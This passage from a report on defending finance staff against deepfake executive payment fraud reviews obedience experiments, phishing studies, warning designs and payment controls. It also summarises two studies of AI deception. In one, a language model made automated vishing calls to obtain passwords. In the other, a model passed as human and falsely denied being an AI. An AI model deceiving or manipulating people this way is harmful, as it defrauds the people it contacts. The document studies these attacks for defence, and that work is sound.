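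They have not run this trial. Distinguishing an APR of 60% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards would require about 350 attacks in each condition, or 1,400 altogether, plus the genuine requests. Language models could write that many scenarios, but the results would reflect patterns in the writing of whichever model produced the scenarios. Reported cases are more realistic, but there are far too few of them.

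Role-play falls between the two. Trained operators would attack participants over real phone and video channels, preferably during routine work. But participants have to consent, and someone who expects a fake chief executive this month may be more suspicious than usual, or may relax because the money isn't real. Ho and colleagues therefore want researchers to report what participants knew alongside every result. Each person could also face only a few attacks before learning the pattern, so 1,400 attacks would require several hundred people.

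The design leaves out the third approach to preventing fraud. None of the four conditions tests a callback rule or a second approver without any automated analysis, so a company couldn't learn from the results whether a cheap rule works as well as the software. Running all four conditions with and without a compulsory callback would answer that, but it would double the size of the trial.

Researchers could also simulate a perfect detector. The operator who plays the fake Martin knows that the voice is a clone and can trigger the warning on Dana's screen by hand. Researchers could vary the warning's timing and wording, and whether the payment system holds the money, then count how many people still pay. Every fake call would trigger a warning, so any remaining losses on those calls would come from late warnings or failed responses.

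## Whether people heed warnings and carry out checks under pressure

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment that looks a lot like a fraudulent payment call, with a drug in place of the money. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before they could give it to the patient.

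Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the dose, although the hospital's rules did not allow telephone orders for medication and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

The label on the box was a kind of warning, and it was correct and available for the nurses to read before they acted. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest said they had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A deepfake alert could fail in either way. A badge beside Martin's face is harder to overlook than small print, so good design can probably fix much of the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because Dana might read the alert and still assume that the chief executive knows what he is doing.

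### When nurses could ask a colleague

A later version of the experiment had almost the opposite result. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson reported phoning 18 hospital nurses in the name of a real physician the nurses knew and ordering an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses could consult colleagues, and only two prepared to give the overdose. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the refusals to the chance to discuss the order with others. But Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

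Dana's situation partly resembles both experiments. The fake Martin uses a familiar name, as Rank and Jacobson's caller did, and their result suggests that a familiar name alone doesn't guarantee obedience. But their nurses knew the toxic effects of Valium, whereas a £180,000 payment to a new supplier could be legitimate. A fraudster who demands secrecy, as at Arup, also keeps the target from consulting colleagues.

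Having colleagues in the room doesn't always help either. Simply Psychology also covers a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order. Half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to obey when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the actor behaved more hierarchically, though these associations don't establish the cause.

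*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watch a supposed senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of these students, 38 challenged him directly, and those under a higher mental load did so more often, which the researchers had not expected. The students saw the failure happen and only had to speak up, but a heavy workload may still stop Dana from noticing that something is wrong.

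*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give someone what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. Across all versions, 43.6% of the 740 participants went up to the maximum. The experimenter's legitimacy and directiveness affected how many did so, as did pressure from other people to disobey. A fraudster can gain similar legitimacy by using a cloned voice, and can keep away anyone who might object by calling the target privately.

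Asking staff what they would do is a poor substitute for these experiments. Hofling's team described the telephone order to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. They were different people from the nurses who took the calls, and most were students, so the gap between what nurses say and what they do may be smaller than it looks. Still, a company learns very little from a survey in which nearly everyone in its accounts department says they would challenge a suspicious order from Martin.

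### Separating authority from urgency

Hofling's caller, Dr Smith, always presented himself as a doctor in a hurry, so the study could not separate the effect of authority from that of urgency. Workplace phishing exercises come closer to doing so, because a company can send differently worded messages to thousands of employees and count the clicks.

In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018), Williams, Hinds and Joinson rated nine simulated phishing emails for how strongly each used authority and urgency. The emails had been sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Authority cues made employees more likely to click. For comparing cues, the number of different emails matters more than the number of employees, and there were only nine. Those emails presumably also differed in subject, layout and supposed sender.

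*Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing* reports an exercise that tested five specially designed emails on about 56,000 staff at a multinational financial company. The emails used three of Cialdini's principles, separately and in combination. Social proof worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity, the closest of the three to deadline pressure. This ranking fits the Arup fraud rather well, since the employee had already doubted a finance chief's order before the meeting added a group of apparent colleagues.

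*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) contradicts both studies. It found no meaningful relationship between unsafe behaviour and either authority or urgency, possibly because staff had become used to such messages. Messages that combined cues such as an appeal to help someone, an internal sender and personal details led to more unsafe behaviour, with a relative increase of about 15% for the most effective combination. These results suggest that a fraudster impersonating Martin would do better to ask Dana for a favour than to insist on a deadline.

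Laboratory studies do not always separate the effects of authority and urgency. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) includes a synthetic-voice version of its attacks, but in its authority message a finance chief asks the recipient to open a report *urgently* and confirm its status the same day. Any effect of that message could come from the sender's rank, the urgency or both.

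So authority probably helps an attacker in many workplaces, but whether urgency adds to the effect is uncertain. These results also concern clicks, which take a second and often little thought. Dana has to enter an amount, a payee and an account number, which leaves more time for doubts. But Dana also has someone waiting on the line, unlike an employee reading a phishing email.

### An AI on the phone

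*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tests a situation closer to Dana's call. Vishing is phishing by voice. The researchers connected a language model to speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a telephone service, and used the system to call 240 people recruited online. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls in random order, two harmless and one malicious. The researchers did not tell participants that the callers were machines or that one was an attacker.

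In the malicious call, the system posed as a partner company's chief executive who wanted the boss's direct number, someone from human resources who wanted the secretary's social security number, or an IT specialist who wanted the secretary's password. All the information was fictitious. Participants gave away the boss's number in 49 of 80 calls, the social security number in 40 of 80 and the password in 35 of 80.

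The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people, with stronger instructions each time.

| What participants heard beforehand | Disclosed | Refused | Deferred | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Also: don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Also: examples of what is confidential | 23 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| Also: the company has suffered such attacks, and staff must protect it | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

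(The "other" column covers technical faults and participants who gave false information on purpose.)

The instructions cut disclosure by more than half, but a third of the people given the strongest warning still gave the information away. Refusals rose sharply when the instructions listed what not to disclose. Adding the story about past attacks made little further difference, and with 60 people in each wave, that difference could easily be chance. Even so, a company would do well to tell Dana exactly which requests need a callback before it spends money on frightening videos about deepfakes.

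Of the 116 people who didn't disclose, the 48 who deferred are the most interesting group for voluntary checks. The paper describes them as starting a callback procedure. They offered to transfer the caller to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, and the system hung up. It is encouraging that many people will move a request elsewhere without being sure that it is fraudulent. But this isn't quite out-of-band verification, since a determined attacker could have sent the email.

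It is hard to say whether Dana would do better or worse than these participants. They had no job to lose and no company money to protect, and they may have thought they were supposed to be helpful. The caller was also a stranger to them, whereas Dana would hear a voice that sounds like Martin's. The advice "don't give information to unknown callers" doesn't help if Dana thinks the caller is Martin.

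### Ten people, four people and an app

Ashraf cites compliance rates of 46% for a language model and 18% for human operators. These figures come from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), whose experiment was quite unlike a payment call.

The study examined romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online over weeks or months and then draws them into a fake investment. The researchers asked 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, to text with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a language model instructed to pass as human.

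On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless mobile app. The percentages correspond to ten people who complied with the model and four who complied with the human. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some of the difference may reflect which app people wanted.

The participants also rated the model as more trustworthy overall and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. They found it better company, and one called it "a very good listener". This is useful evidence about slow, friendly frauds, such as when someone posing as a supplier gets to know an accounts clerk before changing the bank details. It is weak evidence about urgent ones, such as when someone posing as the chief executive phones to demand a payment within the hour, because the partners in the study had no rank, set no deadline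 and asked for no money. They also had no face or voice, so the result cannot show how well people resist a deepfake.

One participant who suspected that their partner might be an AI asked it directly, and believed the model's reply that it was typing between work projects. Dana could make the same mistake by asking the fake Martin whether he is real. People in doubt do check, but they may do it by asking the impostor, who has every reason to lie.

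### Warnings during a call

Unlike the vishing experiment, which gave instructions before the call, *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings during one. In the study, 98 people in Korea listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, with the words also on screen. One group got no help. A second got a single AI warning when the caller asked for financial information. At every stage, the third saw the software's prediction of what the caller would say next. Participants rated their suspicion five times.

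| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| The listener's alleged involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| A "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Request for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Notice of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed clearly only in the last two stages. Without a warning, suspicion rose when the caller asked about money and then dropped again. With either kind of warning, it rose higher and mostly stayed there. The single warning did almost as well as the continuous predictions, and it doesn't require people to keep reading during the call. The statistical evidence is only moderate, since Kim and colleagues compared the groups at five stages and neither late difference would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons.

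People who are suspicious may also still comply. The participants knew beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, and they only listened, so they had no chance to pay or hang up. The Arup employee was suspicious before the video call but still transferred the money. An attacker can also counter a warning. Kim and colleagues give the example of a fake prosecutor who responds to an alert by producing forged court documents.

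General warnings about fakes seem to do less. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some listeners that a hostile actor was targeting a platform's users, and told others that they were evaluating promising new voice technology. What listeners were told had no overall effect on how accurately they marked synthetic speech. A label certifying a recording's origin didn't change accuracy either, but listeners with the label spent about 32 seconds less on each recording. If meeting software displays a reassuring mark, Dana may look less carefully.

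Even a correct, specific warning may not undo the effect of what someone has seen. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that people who had been told a video was fake were still influenced by it. Sending money is different from forming an opinion, though, because a person who accepts that a payment request is fake has an obvious reason to stop. The more likely danger is that Dana accepts that the picture may be fake but still thinks the secret acquisition is real. Dana might then pay because of the text message that follows.

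The closest everyday comparison is the warning a bank shows customers who are about to make a payment. Britain's figures for authorised payment fraud can't be used to measure how often these warnings work, because the figures count only completed payments and so leave out customers who saw a warning and stopped. A bank could measure a new warning's effect by showing it to a random half of customers making similar payments, if it could justify leaving the other half without one.

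### Training people after they fail

Many companies try to improve these odds by sending fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 17 such campaigns, covering 19,341 staff at an American university between 2016 and 2020. On average, staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6% to the security team.

People who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, clicking and seeing the lesson still raised the chance of clicking next time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that a mistake without consequences may make some people bolder.

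Lesson pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, and those that urged people to report suspicious messages, largely removed the effect, while pages that pointed out the clues in the email made it slightly worse. As in the vishing experiment, people seem to have done better with an action to take than with a list of things to notice. For Dana, that would mean practising the callback, ideally on genuine payments as well as fake ones.

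Some people have habits that protect them even when they suspect nothing. One participant in *Engineered Persuasion* would normally look for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking the link in an email.

### Alerts, rules and blocks

Companies can choose how much a safeguard relies on the person under pressure. With an advisory alert, Dana sees a warning that the voice may be synthetic but can still send the payment. Under a waivable rule, Dana must make a callback unless there is a good reason to skip it. With a block, the payment system holds the money until someone who wasn't on the call has confirmed the request, and neither Dana nor Martin can release it.

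Hofling's hospital had a rule of the second kind, which banned telephone orders. But the nurses said doctors often gave them anyway and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. Breaking the rule had become normal, so Dr Smith's call didn't stand out. A locked cabinet that only a pharmacist could open would have kept the nurses from getting the drug, however they felt about Dr Smith.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the person. A company gets 2,000 requests for large payments a year, of which 10 are fraudulent. Its software flags 8 of the frauds and 100 of the genuine requests. Staff make a callback for half of the flagged requests, and a callback exposes nine frauds in ten. Under a callback rule that staff may waive, they skip the call for 10% of genuine requests but 40% of fraudulent ones, because the fraudster presses them to.

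| Control | Frauds stopped | Genuine payments held up |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory alert | 3.6 | 50 |
| Callback rule that staff may waive | 5.4 | 1,791 |
| Block on flagged payments | 7.2 | 100 |
| Block on all large payments | 9.0 | 1,990 |

The waivable rule gives little protection for the trouble it causes. A fraudster asks for an exception every time, while the real Martin asks only occasionally, so staff are most likely to skip the callback when the request is fraudulent. An auditor would find that staff made the callback for about 90% of requests and might wrongly conclude that the company was well protected.

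The advisory alert could be much better or much worse than the table suggests. If staff followed it up as rarely as Hofling's nurses refused (1 in 22), it would stop 0.3 frauds a year. If they followed it up as often as Rank and Jacobson's nurses refused (16 in 18), it would stop 6.4. These figures aren't forecasts for a finance department, but the wide range reflects how little anyone knows. The block on flagged payments stops 7.2 in both cases, because it works whether or not Dana believes the warning. The main argument for enforcement is that a company can routinely test whether a block works, whereas nobody can predict how often staff will act on a warning.

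Enforcement also makes it easier to refuse, because Dana can truthfully say that the system won't release the money. The nurses who obeyed Dr Smith had no such excuse, and if they had refused, they would have had to face an angry doctor on their own.

In the example, blocking every large payment instead of only the flagged ones stops 1.8 more frauds but holds up 1,890 more genuine requests. At £20 per callback, the extra checks cost £37,800. They save money if the average fraud would take more than £21,000, so they are well worth it at £180,000 but not at £5,000. This calculation leaves out the damage from the delays themselves. A supplier may refuse to ship, or a purchase may fall through because the only person who could confirm it was on a plane.

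False alarms are a problem for all of these controls. Only 8 of the 108 flagged requests in the example are frauds. Staff who have followed up a dozen false alerts may stop reading them, so the assumption that they act on half may be too optimistic. They can't ignore a block, but they can complain about it, split payments to stay under the limit or ask a friendly colleague to confirm without checking. If the block is too broad, senior people, who face most of the delays, may have it switched off.

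Someone also has to be able to lift the block in a real emergency. If the chief executive can do it by phoning the IT department, the fraudster will make the same call and pressure an IT technician instead of Dana. Only people whom a caller can't easily reach or rush should therefore be able to release the money, such as two directors who must both sign in from their own accounts. They will be slow, and the company will sometimes lose a deal because of the delay.
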